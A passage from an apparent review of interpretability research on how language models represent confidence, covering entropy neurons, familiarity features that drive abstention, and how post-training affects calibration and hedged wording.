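Stolfo and colleagues found the same tradeoff in GPT-2 Small's strongest entropy neuron, 11.2378 (neuron 2378 in layer 11, the last layer). They clipped its activation, resetting it to its average whenever it rose higher. This slightly lowered the loss on tokens the model already predicted well and raised it on tokens where the model was confidently wrong. In one example, the model was almost certain that "otherapy" would follow "Mes". It was wrong, but the neuron's activity limited the loss. The strongest entropy neuron in Llama 2 7B showed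 the same pattern.

The researchers' hedging mechanism flattens the model's next-token probabilities but doesn't affect its wording, so the model can still write a sentence without words like "perhaps".

Repeated text shows the effect most clearly. The researchers repeated 100 tokens of web text to make a 200-token sequence. In the second half, induction heads can copy from the first, so GPT-2 Small becomes very confident, and the activation of neuron 11.2378 rises. When the researchers clipped the neuron's activation to its average from the first half, entropy fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been keeping the model from becoming even more confident. For six-token phrases that recur naturally in web text, entropy fell by at most 20%.

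Clipping either of two other entropy neurons, 11.584 and 11.2123, on the repeated sequences slightly raised the entropy instead, so those two had been making the model more confident. Neuron 11.2870 raises entropy only during the first few tokens of a repetition. Copying is riskiest then, because a second "Mr." may introduce someone other than the Mr. Smith mentioned earlier.

The induction heads help activate neuron 11.2378. When the researchers forced the main one, L5H1, to attend only to the first token, which effectively switches it off, the neuron's average activation fell from about 9 to about 4. When they instead replaced the head's output with its average output during repetition, the activation stayed near 8. The neuron therefore responds mainly to a general signal that the text is repeating, and much less to which word comes next. This signal seems to reach it indirectly, through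 a later attention head and the MLPs in layers 8 to 10.

This resembles how the Name Movers and L10H7 interact, where copying also triggers a mechanism that limits its effect. But L10H7 lowers the logit of the copied word, whereas 11.2378 flattens the whole probability distribution.

### Token frequency neurons

When a model is very uncertain about the next token, a reasonable fallback is to give each token a probability close to its overall frequency. Stolfo and colleagues tested whether Pythia-410M does this, using its public training data to calculate those frequencies. The model's predictions tended to be closer to the token frequencies when the predictions had higher entropy.

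They then looked for neurons that control this fallback. They defined a frequency direction in the space of logits, made up of each token's log frequency minus the average. Adding it to the logits raises those of common tokens and lowers those of rare ones. They ablated neurons in the last layer twice, once normally and once while holding the logits' position along the frequency direction fixed. For a few neurons, holding it fixed removed much of the ablation's effect on the loss, about 60% in the clearest cases in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1B.

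One of these neurons, 23.417 in Pythia-410M, usually raises entropy and moves the prediction closer to the overall token frequencies, even though its weights lower the probability of common tokens and raise that of rare ones. This happens because the model predicts common tokens more often than their frequency justifies. If "the" made up 5% of all text and an uncertain model gave it 9%, lowering "the" would bring the prediction closer to the true frequency and spread probability over more words.

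The same neuron made the model more confident on the repeated sequences, where its activation rose and ablating it increased entropy. Ablation also raised the loss slightly on tokens the model predicted well and lowered it by more on tokens it predicted badly, the reverse of the pattern for 11.2378. A likely reason is that the copied token is often rare, so suppressing common alternatives gives it a larger share of the probability. A neuron that suppresses common words can therefore lower or raise confidence, depending on which words are likely in that context.

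### How L10H7 affects calibration

McDougall and colleagues measured how each attention head in GPT-2 Small affects the model's confidence by subtracting the head's direct contribution from the logits. Most heads lower the entropy of the prediction, as expected of components that help identify the next word. L10H7, the copy-suppressing head, stood out for raising it, and two other negative heads, L11H10 and L8H10, also raised it noticeably.

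Higher entropy could make calibration better or worse, so the researchers also compared the model's confidence with how often it was right. They summarised the result in an overconfidence score, which is 0 for a calibrated model and 1, the maximum, for one that is always completely certain.

The first version of their paper, from October 2023, contradicts itself about the result. A figure caption says that L10H7 decreases overconfidence, but the text says that removing the head changes the model from overconfident to underconfident. Removing a head that reduces overconfidence should make the model more overconfident. The caption is probably right, since it agrees with the head's effect on entropy and with the paper's suggestion that negative heads may reduce overconfidence. If so, GPT-2 Small is underconfident overall with L10H7's direct effect and overconfident without it.

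Even then, McDougall and colleagues caution that the effect may be "merely incidental" to the reason the head formed. An overall score can also hide errors that cancel out. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) examined 12 language models and found groups of inputs where the models were overconfident or underconfident, which overall measures had missed. So even if removing L10H7 moves the average past zero, that doesn't show that the head improves calibration on every kind of text.

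### Tests in newer and instruction-tuned models

The models in these experiments mostly predict web text, whereas developers train chat models further to follow instructions. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) found that this further training tends to raise confidence without a matching gain in accuracy. The training may do this by weakening the entropy neurons.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) examined whether entropy neurons explain the difference in confidence between base and post-trained models in three families, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. It identified ten entropy neurons in each model. Each pair of base and post-trained models shared eight to ten of these neurons, and their weights barely differed. The paper concludes that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence, but this goes further than its evidence, which consists only of last-layer weights.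 Changes in earlier layers could make the same neurons more or less active, and the study neither measured their activity nor ablated them.

*INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev et al., 2026) ablates entropy neurons in instruction-tuned models during retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers using documents that a search system has found. In three models, replacing the activity of 30 entropy neurons with its average consistently lowered entropy when the models answered questions about a passage. Doing the same to 50 random neurons in the same layer had almost no effect. Entropy neurons therefore still flatten predictions after instruction tuning.

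Kuleshova and colleagues also found that induction heads have two opposing effects on confidence. On correct answers that relied heavily on copying, ablating five induction heads made the right answer less likely and raised entropy, so on balance the heads increase confidence. But ablating them also reduced the activity of the entropy neurons, which means the heads normally help activate neurons that lower confidence. Stolfo and colleagues found the same interaction on repeated text.

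The interaction could be a problem for systems that use high entropy to flag answers the model may have made up. An answer copied correctly from a document might activate entropy neurons and look uncertain. In one comparison, Kuleshova and colleagues looked at Qwen3-8B answers that entropy flagged as wrong even though the induction heads were active, and found that only 8.1% were wrong. They therefore multiply entropy by a measure of how inactive the induction heads are, which lowers the score when the model seems to be copying.

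Results varied across models and tasks. Such detectors are commonly measured by the chance that a made-up answer gets a higher score than a sound one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On long answers to search questions, this chance rose for Llama 2 7B from 0.65 with the highest entropy in the answer to 0.72 with the new method. On short answers about a passage, where the comparison was with average entropy, it rose from 0.79 to 0.80 for Qwen3-8B and fell from 0.83 to 0.82 for Mistral 7B. Even the larger gain doesn't show that entropy neurons caused the problem. Inactive induction heads are themselves a sign of a made-up answer, so adding that information would help even if entropy neurons did not exist.

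*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini et al., 2025) tested whether entropy neurons affect which answer a model gives, using five models without instruction tuning. The prompts stated something false and then asked for it again, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". A model might copy "Italy", give the answer it learned in training, "France", or say something else. Setting the entropy neurons to their average values changed the category of 0.1% to 1.0% of answers. In Phi-1.5 and Llama 3 8B, this effect was larger than that of about 99% of random sets of neurons, compared with 91% in Mistral 7B.

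The paper concludes that entropy neurons suppress copying from the context, but the evidence is uneven. Ablating these neurons had the clearest effect in cases where the model had originally given neither the copied nor the learned answer. In Llama 3 8B, 6.2% of these cases changed to the copied answer, compared with 0.2% after random ablations. Changes from the learned answer to the copied one were more frequent than after random ablations only in Phi-1.5 and Mistral 7B, and were less frequent in GPT-2, Llama 3 8B and Pythia-1.4B.

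One would expect small changes from neurons that leave the ranking of tokens mostly intact. The researchers always took the model's most likely token, so a flatter or sharper prediction would change the answer only if two tokens were nearly tied or if the neuron also had some direct effect.

It is also unclear whether the studies of newer models examined the same neurons. In Llama 3 8B, Tighidet and colleagues found that the neurons writing into the ignored directions had smaller output weights than most. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* considered only the quarter of neurons with the largest weights, so it may have missed such neurons in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B.

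### Token probabilities and factual reliability

A model can predict text with well-calibrated probabilities and still be a poor source of facts. If it answers a set of questions with 20% confidence and gets 20% of them right, it is perfectly calibrated on that set, but most of its answers are wrong. Calibration only lets users treat the low confidence as a warning that an answer is probably wrong.

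The probability of a single token may not measure confidence in a fact. A model asked for the capital of France could begin with "Paris", "It's" or "The", so high entropy at that point may reflect several ways of phrasing one answer. An entropy neuron flattens the probabilities in the same way whether the competing tokens are different facts or different wordings.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured confidence in the meaning of an answer instead. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers meant "Paris", the confidence was 70%. They then used trivia, factual questions and mathematics problems to check whether the most common answer was right about as often as this confidence implied.

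Base models, which have had no further training after learning to predict text, were usually well calibrated when they answered directly, even though their training only scores individual tokens. To explain this, Nakkiran and colleagues argue that if a model were right only 60% of the time when 70% of its answers agreed, it could reduce its loss by making those answers less likely. Training should find such an easy improvement, provided the model can tell from the question alone how its answers will be distributed.

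They tested this condition by training small add-ons for Qwen2.5 models to predict the distribution of final answers directly from a maths question. Where the add-on predicted it accurately, the model tended to be well calibrated. When base models reasoned step by step, their final answers were harder to predict from the question and the models became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many samples disagreed with it.

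Token-level training makes a base model's confidence informative about factual correctness when the model answers directly. But good calibration is little indication of how much the model knows. Nakkiran and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error in these cases, and even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated. Many instruction-tuned models were overconfident by the same measure, so the result doesn't apply to most of the systems people use.

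None of this shows that entropy neurons calibrate a model's confidence in whole answers. Stolfo and colleagues studied next-token prediction, used entropy as a rough proxy for confidence, and left question answering to later work. Kuleshova and colleagues showed that the neurons change entropy while a model answers questions, but not that this change brings the model's confidence closer to its accuracy. A direct test would be to ablate the neurons in a base model, sample its answers again, and check whether the share of answers that agree still matches how often they are right.

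## How models decide to say they do not know

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the fragment "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", although Michael Batkin is an invented name. Training a model to continue text favours this kind of answer, because sentences that begin this way usually name a sport. But when a user asks in a chat which sport Batkin plays, Haiku apologises and says it can find no record of him. Naming a sport is a hallucination, a fluent statement of fact with no knowledge behind it, and the apology is an abstention. To produce the abstention, something has to make an apology more likely than the name of a sport. Flattening the probabilities could not do this, because it leaves the most likely word in place.

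### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for an internal signal of familiarity in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They discarded the cases in between.

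They then checked which sparse-autoencoder features were active on the last token of each name. An unknown-entity feature had to fire on a much larger share of unknown names than of known ones, and a known-entity feature had to do the reverse. To find features that worked for all four types of entity, and not just for songs, for example, the researchers ranked them by their lowest score across the types. The highest-ranked features came from the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, a known-entity feature fires on "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine", and an unknown-entity feature fires on "Wilson Brown", "Turquoise Submarine" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

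These features track familiarity and also affect behaviour. The researchers tested the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity feature to the residual stream raised the abstention rate to almost 100%, and in another test it made the model decline a question about a famous player. Editing the weights so that no component could write along this feature's direction greatly reduced abstention. Adding the known-entity feature reduced it only slightly, although in one example the model then invented facts about Wilson Brown, who does not exist. The added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream vector, which is a very strong intervention. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

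The unknown-entity feature also interferes with recall. In Gemma 2, early attention heads gather the parts of a name into its last token, and later heads move facts from that token to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. Two of these later heads in the 2B model, L18H5 and L20H3, attend more to the names of known entities than to those of unknown ones. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-entity feature at a name, these heads attended less to that name, even for known entities. Adding the known-entity feature had the opposite effect. The S-Inhibition Heads in GPT-2 Small also lower attention scores, but they do so by changing the query, whereas the unknown-entity feature acts at the position being attended to.

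Gemma 2 therefore seems to combine detection with inhibition. A feature turns on for an unfamiliar name, and the model then abstains. Removing the feature removes much of the abstention, as expected with positive detection. The same feature also inhibits the retrieval of facts. The experiments don't show whether the chat model leans towards abstaining before it has read any name.

### The "can't answer" circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

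Lindsey and colleagues found such a leaning in Haiku. In the attribution graph for the question about Batkin, features related to sports push the model to name a sport, much as they might in the unfinished sentence. They are outweighed by a parallel pathway through the "can't answer" features, which seem to be on by default in any dialogue. In other conversations, these features are active when the assistant disputes a user's premise or says that it lacks information.

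A group of "unknown name" features strengthens them further. The tokens of "Michael Batkin" activate this group, and so does a feature that responds to first names in general. The model may therefore also treat any name as unfamiliar by default, until something else suppresses these features.

In the question about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate the "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" group that would otherwise lead Haiku to apologize instead of answering. The Jordan features also help supply the answer, and with little competing against the sports pathway, Haiku answers "Basketball".

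The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly. One test used a question about Josh Batson, a member of their team, whose papers Haiku says it can't name with confidence.

| Question | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Activate "known answer" features | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | Inhibit "known answer" features | Sometimes replies with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
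| Jordan's sport | Activate "unknown name" features | Does not abstain |
| A paper by Batson | Activate "known answer" features | Hallucinates instead of abstaining |

Most of these results fit the proposed circuit, and the effect on the Batson question grew steadily as the researchers turned up the "known answer" features. Their failure to make the model abstain about Jordan fits less well. Jordan's "known answer" features may still have been active and kept the "can't answer" features below their threshold, but the researchers call the result unexpected and don't offer this explanation. They also needed interventions much stronger than the features' normal activity to get interesting effects. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

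### Hallucination as misplaced inhibition

If recognising a name suppresses a model's default "I don't know" response, the model should be most likely to hallucinate when it recognises the name but lacks the particular fact. This seems to explain why Haiku wrongly credited Andrej Karpathy with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks".

The weakly active "known answer" features inhibited the abstention, and Haiku then produced the most plausible title it could for a deep-learning researcher. The guess drew on real knowledge about Karpathy, but that knowledge did not include a paper he wrote. For Batson, whose name Haiku did not recognise, no "known answer" features were active, so the default abstention stayed on.

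The label "known answer" therefore overstates what these features detect. They appear to respond largely to whether the subject is familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether the model has the fact. Ferrando and colleagues encountered the same problem when they searched for features that separate right from wrong answers when a model does not abstain. In Gemma 2B, an earlier Google chat model, they found one that also fires on text about undisclosed or unexplained matters. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, this feature is more active before the wrong one only about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

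Such cases are hard to fix because the inhibitory link itself works normally. Making the "can't answer" features harder to inhibit would prevent some false answers, but it would also make the model decline questions it can answer.

### A small model that answers by default

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) reports the opposite default in Qwen3-1.7B, an open model from Alibaba. The study uses a new test, ConfabQA, with 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Of these, 143 ask about well-known facts from before the model's training cutoff, 153 about obscure facts from the same period, and 488 about later events. Without the obscure questions, the test couldn't distinguish a model's response to ignorance from its response to a recent date.

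Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 questions correctly, got 402 wrong and abstained on 147. Every abstention was on a question about events after the cutoff, even though the model also got 156 of the 296 older questions wrong. Asked who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony, it confidently gave the wrong name. Nearly all of its abstentions began "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". Kazei concludes that Qwen3-1.7B attempts an answer by default and abstains only when something specific triggers it, apparently the mention of a recent date.

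To look for this decision inside the model, Kazei trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the residual stream at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. For questions the model fails to answer correctly, the probe predicts whether it will abstain or give a wrong answer. High accuracy would prove little by itself, because a classifier might do well just by using superficial cues, such as a mention of 2025. Kazei therefore compared the probe with four classifiers that had no access to the model's internal activity. The first used the words of the question, and the second used measurements such as its length and the year it mentions. The third added the question's subject to those measurements, and the fourth also added its difficulty category.

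The probe beat the best of these by 7.4 percentage points overall, and by 9.6 points on questions about events after the cutoff, where the date alone can't separate abstentions from wrong answers. So the model's internal state predicts an abstention better than these features of the wording do. A more powerful text classifier might narrow the gap, and some near-duplicate questions may have appeared in both the training and test data. The probe may also be detecting the first word the model is about to write rather than ignorance, because the direction it found mostly raises the logit of "As".

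Steering along this direction had a similar limitation. The intervention changed the residual stream once, at the last token of the prompt, and the model then wrote its response without further intervention. The table shows results for 30 questions of each kind and gives the size of each change as a multiple of the residual stream's average norm.

| Original response | Push | Opens like an abstention | Final response |
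|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | None | 10% | 0% abstain |
| Wrong answer | 0.9 towards abstention | 97% | 30% abstain |
| Wrong answer | 1.8 towards abstention | 100% | 30% abstain |
| Abstention | 1.2 away from abstention | 0% | 17% abstain, 77% are wrong |
| Correct answer | 1.8 towards abstention | 100% | 53% are correct, 33% are wrong |
| Correct answer | 1.2 away from abstention | 0% | 93% are correct |

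Pushing toward abstention almost always changed the opening, but most wrong answers resumed after "As of". Making the model start with those words, without changing its internal activity, also produced a completed abstention about a third of the time. The direction therefore seems to control the first word, while the rest depends on the text already written and on what the model knows. Pushing away from abstention mostly produced wrong guesses. The same happened in Haiku when the researchers activated "known answer" features for Batkin, so both models can produce a guess once abstention is suppressed. They may differ only in what triggers abstention.

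### How far the two accounts conflict

Qwen3-1.7B never abstained on the older questions, but this is weaker evidence for an attempt-by-default circuit than it seems. Qwen could have a circuit like Haiku's, which makes the model abstain by default, and still answer the Best Actor question. The Academy Awards are a familiar subject, and recognizing them would switch the circuit off, as Karpathy's name did in Haiku. Asking Qwen about people who don't exist would test for this.

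*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four models in Polish with questions about 240 real people and places and 80 invented ones, sampling five answers to each question. Qwen3-14B never abstained in 1,600 answers. Yet a probe of its activity before it answered gave real entities a higher familiarity score than invented ones about 86% of the time. Bielik and PLLuM, two families of models adapted to Polish, also had a familiarity signal and never abstained. In these models, the signal doesn't lead to abstention, at least on these questions.

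Of the four models, only Google's Gemma-4-12B abstained. In a separate experiment with athletes, adding or subtracting a familiarity direction at one layer controlled whether it abstained. Making well-known athletes seem unfamiliar raised abstention from 24% to 100%. Making unknown or invented athletes seem familiar lowered it from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of the invented ones. Random directions of the same length never caused an abstention, and at the strengths where the familiarity direction worked, they made the output nonsense.

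This answers the worry that the earlier studies' interventions were too large. In the formula Brzezinka used, the vector that produced 100% abstention was about 39% as long as the residual stream, and the one that eliminated abstention was about 13%, compared with roughly 200% in the Gemma 2 experiments. But Brzezinka intervened at every token, including those the model had just written, so the total intervention was larger than these figures suggest. The experiment also doesn't show that Gemma-4 normally uses this direction to decide whether to abstain. According to the study, showing that would require intervening only on the prompt, with names that weren't used to find the direction, or tracing the signal's path through the model.

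The results do not show whether abstaining is the model's default. If familiarity inhibits a standing tendency to abstain, removing familiarity should cause abstention. The same intervention should also cause abstention if unfamiliarity triggers it directly, because moving away from "familiar" along a single direction means moving towards "unfamiliar".

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest evidence that models answer by default. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, they studied ten open chat models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They compared the highest logit among tokens that could begin an ordinary answer with the highest among tokens that begin an abstention, such as the start of "Don't know". In 97.6% of cases, whichever was higher correctly predicted whether the full response would abstain. On questions the models should have declined, support for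 answering built up through most of the network. Components that favour abstention mostly acted in the last fifth of the network and were often too weak to outweigh that support.

The researchers identified a small group of attention heads and MLP layers in each model that affect whether it answers or abstains. Moderately amplifying the components that favour abstention reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models tried to answer from about 30% to 20%. Multiplying the output of these components by 1,000 still did not eliminate those attempts, whereas amplifying the components that favour answering almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions.

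This pattern resembles a default answer with a late correction, but it isn't the same, because a signal can arrive late and still be on for every prompt. The models abstained on 32% of the questions they could have answered, a rate no lower than their rate of wrong attempts, which is hard to reconcile with a general bias towards answering. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the components that favour answering, 31.7% of responses switched from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% switched the other way. These components seem to help distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones, since removing them should have increased abstention if they simply pushed the model to answer. Many of the test questions were unanswerable because a passage left out the necessary information, which may involve a different mechanism from failing to recognise a name.

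Llama 3.2 3B abstained far more often than Qwen3-1.7B on ConfabQA. Of the 487 questions about recent events that it did not answer correctly, it abstained on 475, or 97.5%. On PopQA, which asks about entities of varying popularity, Llama abstained 62.9% of the time and Qwen 1.7%. Kazei takes this as a sign that Llama abstains by default, like Haiku and Gemma 2, but a high rate of abstention could also come from a sensitive detector of ignorance. Ferrando and colleagues showed what Gemma 2's features do when a name appears, but this does not show that abstention is already on before the name appears.

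The evidence about Gemma 2 is inconsistent. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) tested the 2B chat version on questions about real and invented entities, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?". A probe separated the two groups perfectly from layer 5 onwards. But steering the model along the direction between its average activations for the two groups made it invent more answers. One autoencoder feature fired on 88% of the invented entities and none of the real ones, yet amplifying it by up to 50 times did not change how often the model abstained.

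This seems to contradict the near-100% abstention that Ferrando and colleagues achieved in the same model. The feature's location could explain part of the discrepancy. Galeone and colleagues amplified a feature in layer 22, after the fact-fetching heads in layers 18 and 20, so it could not have reduced those heads' attention to the name. The unknown-entity features that worked best were in earlier layers. The two studies also used different questions and steering methods, and nobody has compared them under the same conditions. At a minimum, a feature that detects invented names perfectly does not necessarily make the model abstain.

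Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, found a direction in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B that raised or lowered abstention. They computed it from pairs of questions that differed only in whether they named a real or a fictional entity. Directions computed from two unrelated sets of questions worked less well, so the choice of comparison matters. In one example, the unmodified model, allowed to reason before it answered, expressed uncertainty about a fictional film character, so things other than a recent date can make a Qwen3 model hesitate. The direction partly overlaps with the one for refusing harmful requests. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found a much larger overlap in three other models.

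### Whether post-training sets the default

Haiku provides the most direct evidence that the default of declining to answer comes from post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. The same model guesses when it completes an unfinished sentence but abstains in a conversation, and its "can't answer" features get their input from features that respond to the conversational format. A base model hasn't been trained to act as an assistant, so little in its training would produce this default.

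The familiarity signal appears to predate post-training. Ferrando and colleagues found their features with autoencoders trained on the base versions of Gemma 2, yet the features changed how the chat version behaved. Post-training seems to have connected an existing signal to a new response. This would also explain why Qwen3-14B can have a familiarity signal that never affects its behavior.

Developers' published accounts of their training give some support to this view. According to Kazei, Meta's report on Llama 3 describes a stage that teaches the model to abstain on questions it had been answering confidently but incorrectly, while the Qwen3 and Gemma reports describe nothing equivalent. The contrast is less clear for Gemma, because Ferrando and colleagues quote Google's report on Gemma 2 as saying that Google included training data to encourage abstention and so reduce hallucinations.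 Developers also don't publish everything they do, so the absence of such a stage from a report is weak evidence that they didn't use one.

Studies that follow one model through training show that post-training changes abstention, though not always in the intended direction. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tracked a Llama 3.1 base model through the stages of Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe. The model became better at abstaining on some kinds of question but worse on questions that lacked necessary context, where performance dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses). Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers then made abstention worse overall.

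Training can also produce too much abstention. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) examines models that choose "Unknown" on questions they could have answered, and attributes most of the excess to instruction tuning. Smaller Gemma models became more accurate after tuning but also abstained more often. Son and colleagues found that models taught to refuse harmful requests and then to abstain on unknown facts lost much of their ability to answer ordinary factual questions, while models trained in the reverse order kept it.

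An apparently contrary result from Galeone and colleagues provides little evidence about when a default develops. They measured the angle between a direction for detecting invented entities and a direction for producing an abstention in Gemma 2 2B, and found it virtually identical before and after instruction tuning. They infer that pretraining establishes the gap between detection and control. But they read both directions from the model's output weights, as contrasts between words that typically begin different kinds of response. Those weights could stay almost the same even if instruction tuning changed the earlier layers.

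None of these studies isolates the effect of post-training on the default. Qwen3-1.7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Haiku differ in size, pretraining data and architecture as well as post-training. Comparing Qwen3-1.7B with Qwen3-4B suggests that size alone doesn't explain why the Qwen and Llama models differ in how well their internal activity predicts correct answers, but that is separate from whether they abstain by default. ConfabQA's main results cover only models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, and 107 of its 488 supposedly recent questions concern events before the stated cutoff, judging by the dates attached to their answers.

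Kazei proposes changing the post-training recipe while keeping the model family fixed. A decisive version of this experiment would train three copies of one base model identically except for the examples of abstention. One copy would get no such examples, another would learn to abstain only on questions about recent events, and the third would learn to abstain on questions the base model gets wrong. Researchers could then ask all three about invented people, familiar people with obscure careers, and recent events.

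Abstention rates alone can't show whether a model abstains by default or only when it detects an unfamiliar subject. Researchers would also have to check whether abstention features are active before a conversation mentions a specific subject, and then remove the known-entity signal from questions the model normally answers. If the third copy began to abstain and the others kept answering, post-training would have created a default of abstaining that recognition suppresses. If all three behaved alike, the explanation would have to be in the base model.

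## Hedged wording and stated confidence

A model that doesn't abstain can still express doubt, either by hedging ("I think it's Sydney") or by stating a number ("I'm 80% sure"). Neither has to match the probabilities the model uses to choose its words. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 55% and "Canberra" 40%. It might write "I think it's Sydney" and then, when asked how sure it is, reply "95%". The user would infer mild doubt from the hedge and near-certainty from the number, although the model gave "Sydney" a probability of only 55%.

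### How far the measures disagree

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense measured such gaps in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), using MMLU, a test of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They asked each model whether each of the four options was correct, one option at a time. They recorded confidence in three ways: the probability of the token "true", a stated percentage, and a rating in words from "very low" to "very high". To score each method, they sorted the responses into ten bands of confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. This average, called the expected calibration error, is zero for a perfectly calibrated model.

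For the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B, the error was 0.11 using the probability of "true", 0.41 using percentages and 0.45 using ratings in words. Gemma 3 4B had an error of 0.71 for percentages. A model that assigned 96% confidence to every option would have the same error, because only one option in four is right.

Hedges are harder to score, because "probably" has no fixed numerical meaning. Liu and Cohan (2026) therefore estimated the confidence each hedge expresses separately for each model in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* They told 13 models to hedge when uncertain, then estimated the confidence behind each sentence by sampling more answers and counting how many contradicted it. A model's average confidence across all its sentences with "I think" is the value assigned to that phrase for that model.

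Within a task, different hedges expressed similar levels of confidence, with values that typically varied by about 16% of the average in GPT-5 and 8% in Gemini 3.1 Pro. The values also shifted between tasks. In Qwen3-32B, the ranking of hedges had a correlation of 0.88 across tasks, but this fell to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out sentences without a hedge. Whether that model hedges seems more informative than which hedge it chooses.

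### What post-training does to calibration

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) found that post-training made the model less well calibrated than its base version. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes this as a general pattern, in which instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback harm calibration even when accuracy improves. One likely reason is that most benchmarks give "I don't know" a score of zero, the same as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing.

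Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues confirmed the pattern in six newer open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They measured confidence by the probabilities of the answer letters. The average calibration error rose from 0.06 in the base models to 0.19 after instruction tuning, while accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points. Adding the chat template, the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's, raised the error to 0.22, so most of the increase came from the change in the weights.

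In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five pairs of base and post-trained models on 22,267 factual questions. They counted near-certain errors, defined as wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. The base models each made 38 to 104 such errors, and their post-trained versions made 10 to 35 times as many.

The exact multiples are not very reliable, because Qwen3-8B's was 35 in the main comparison and 10 in a follow-up. Post-training also made the models more confident when they were right, so a fairer measure is the share of near-certain answers that were wrong, which can be calculated from the same counts. That share was 2.6% to 3.9% in the base models and 10.5% to 25.6% after post-training. A user who trusted only near-certain answers would have been misled several times as often by the post-trained models.

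Some stages of post-training harm calibration more than others. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the base version of Mistral 7B and a version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than one that had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning restored calibration in a Qwen3-4B model already trained with reinforcement learning, but more reinforcement learning or DPO did not. Huang and colleagues limited how far training could widen the gap between preferred and rejected answers, which reduced the errors that Mistral 7B made with near certainty by up to 35% compared with ordinary DPO.

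For the strongest models, outsiders can usually measure only stated confidence, and the results vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 commercial models on 200 multiple-choice questions. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five models did worse than guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, so post-training doesn't always make a model's stated confidence too high.

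In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of at least 90. Its confidence in those answers averaged about 98, but only 82% of them were right. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the easier version of the test and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

Stated confidence can still help rank problems by how likely a model is to solve them. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. It attempted 87 of them. In a random pair of one success and one failure, the success had the higher stated probability about 71% of the time.

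### A direction for verbal uncertainty

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, looked for the internal source of hedged wording in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They asked the models short factual questions and instructed them to hedge when uncertain. A larger model scored how uncertain each answer sounded. They then averaged the residual stream at the last token of each question, separately for the most uncertain-sounding and the most certain-sounding answers, and subtracted the second average from the first.

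Adding the resulting direction made the model's answers more tentative, and subtracting it made them more assertive. Directions from three different sets of questions were similar, and the one from trivia questions also worked on the other two sets.

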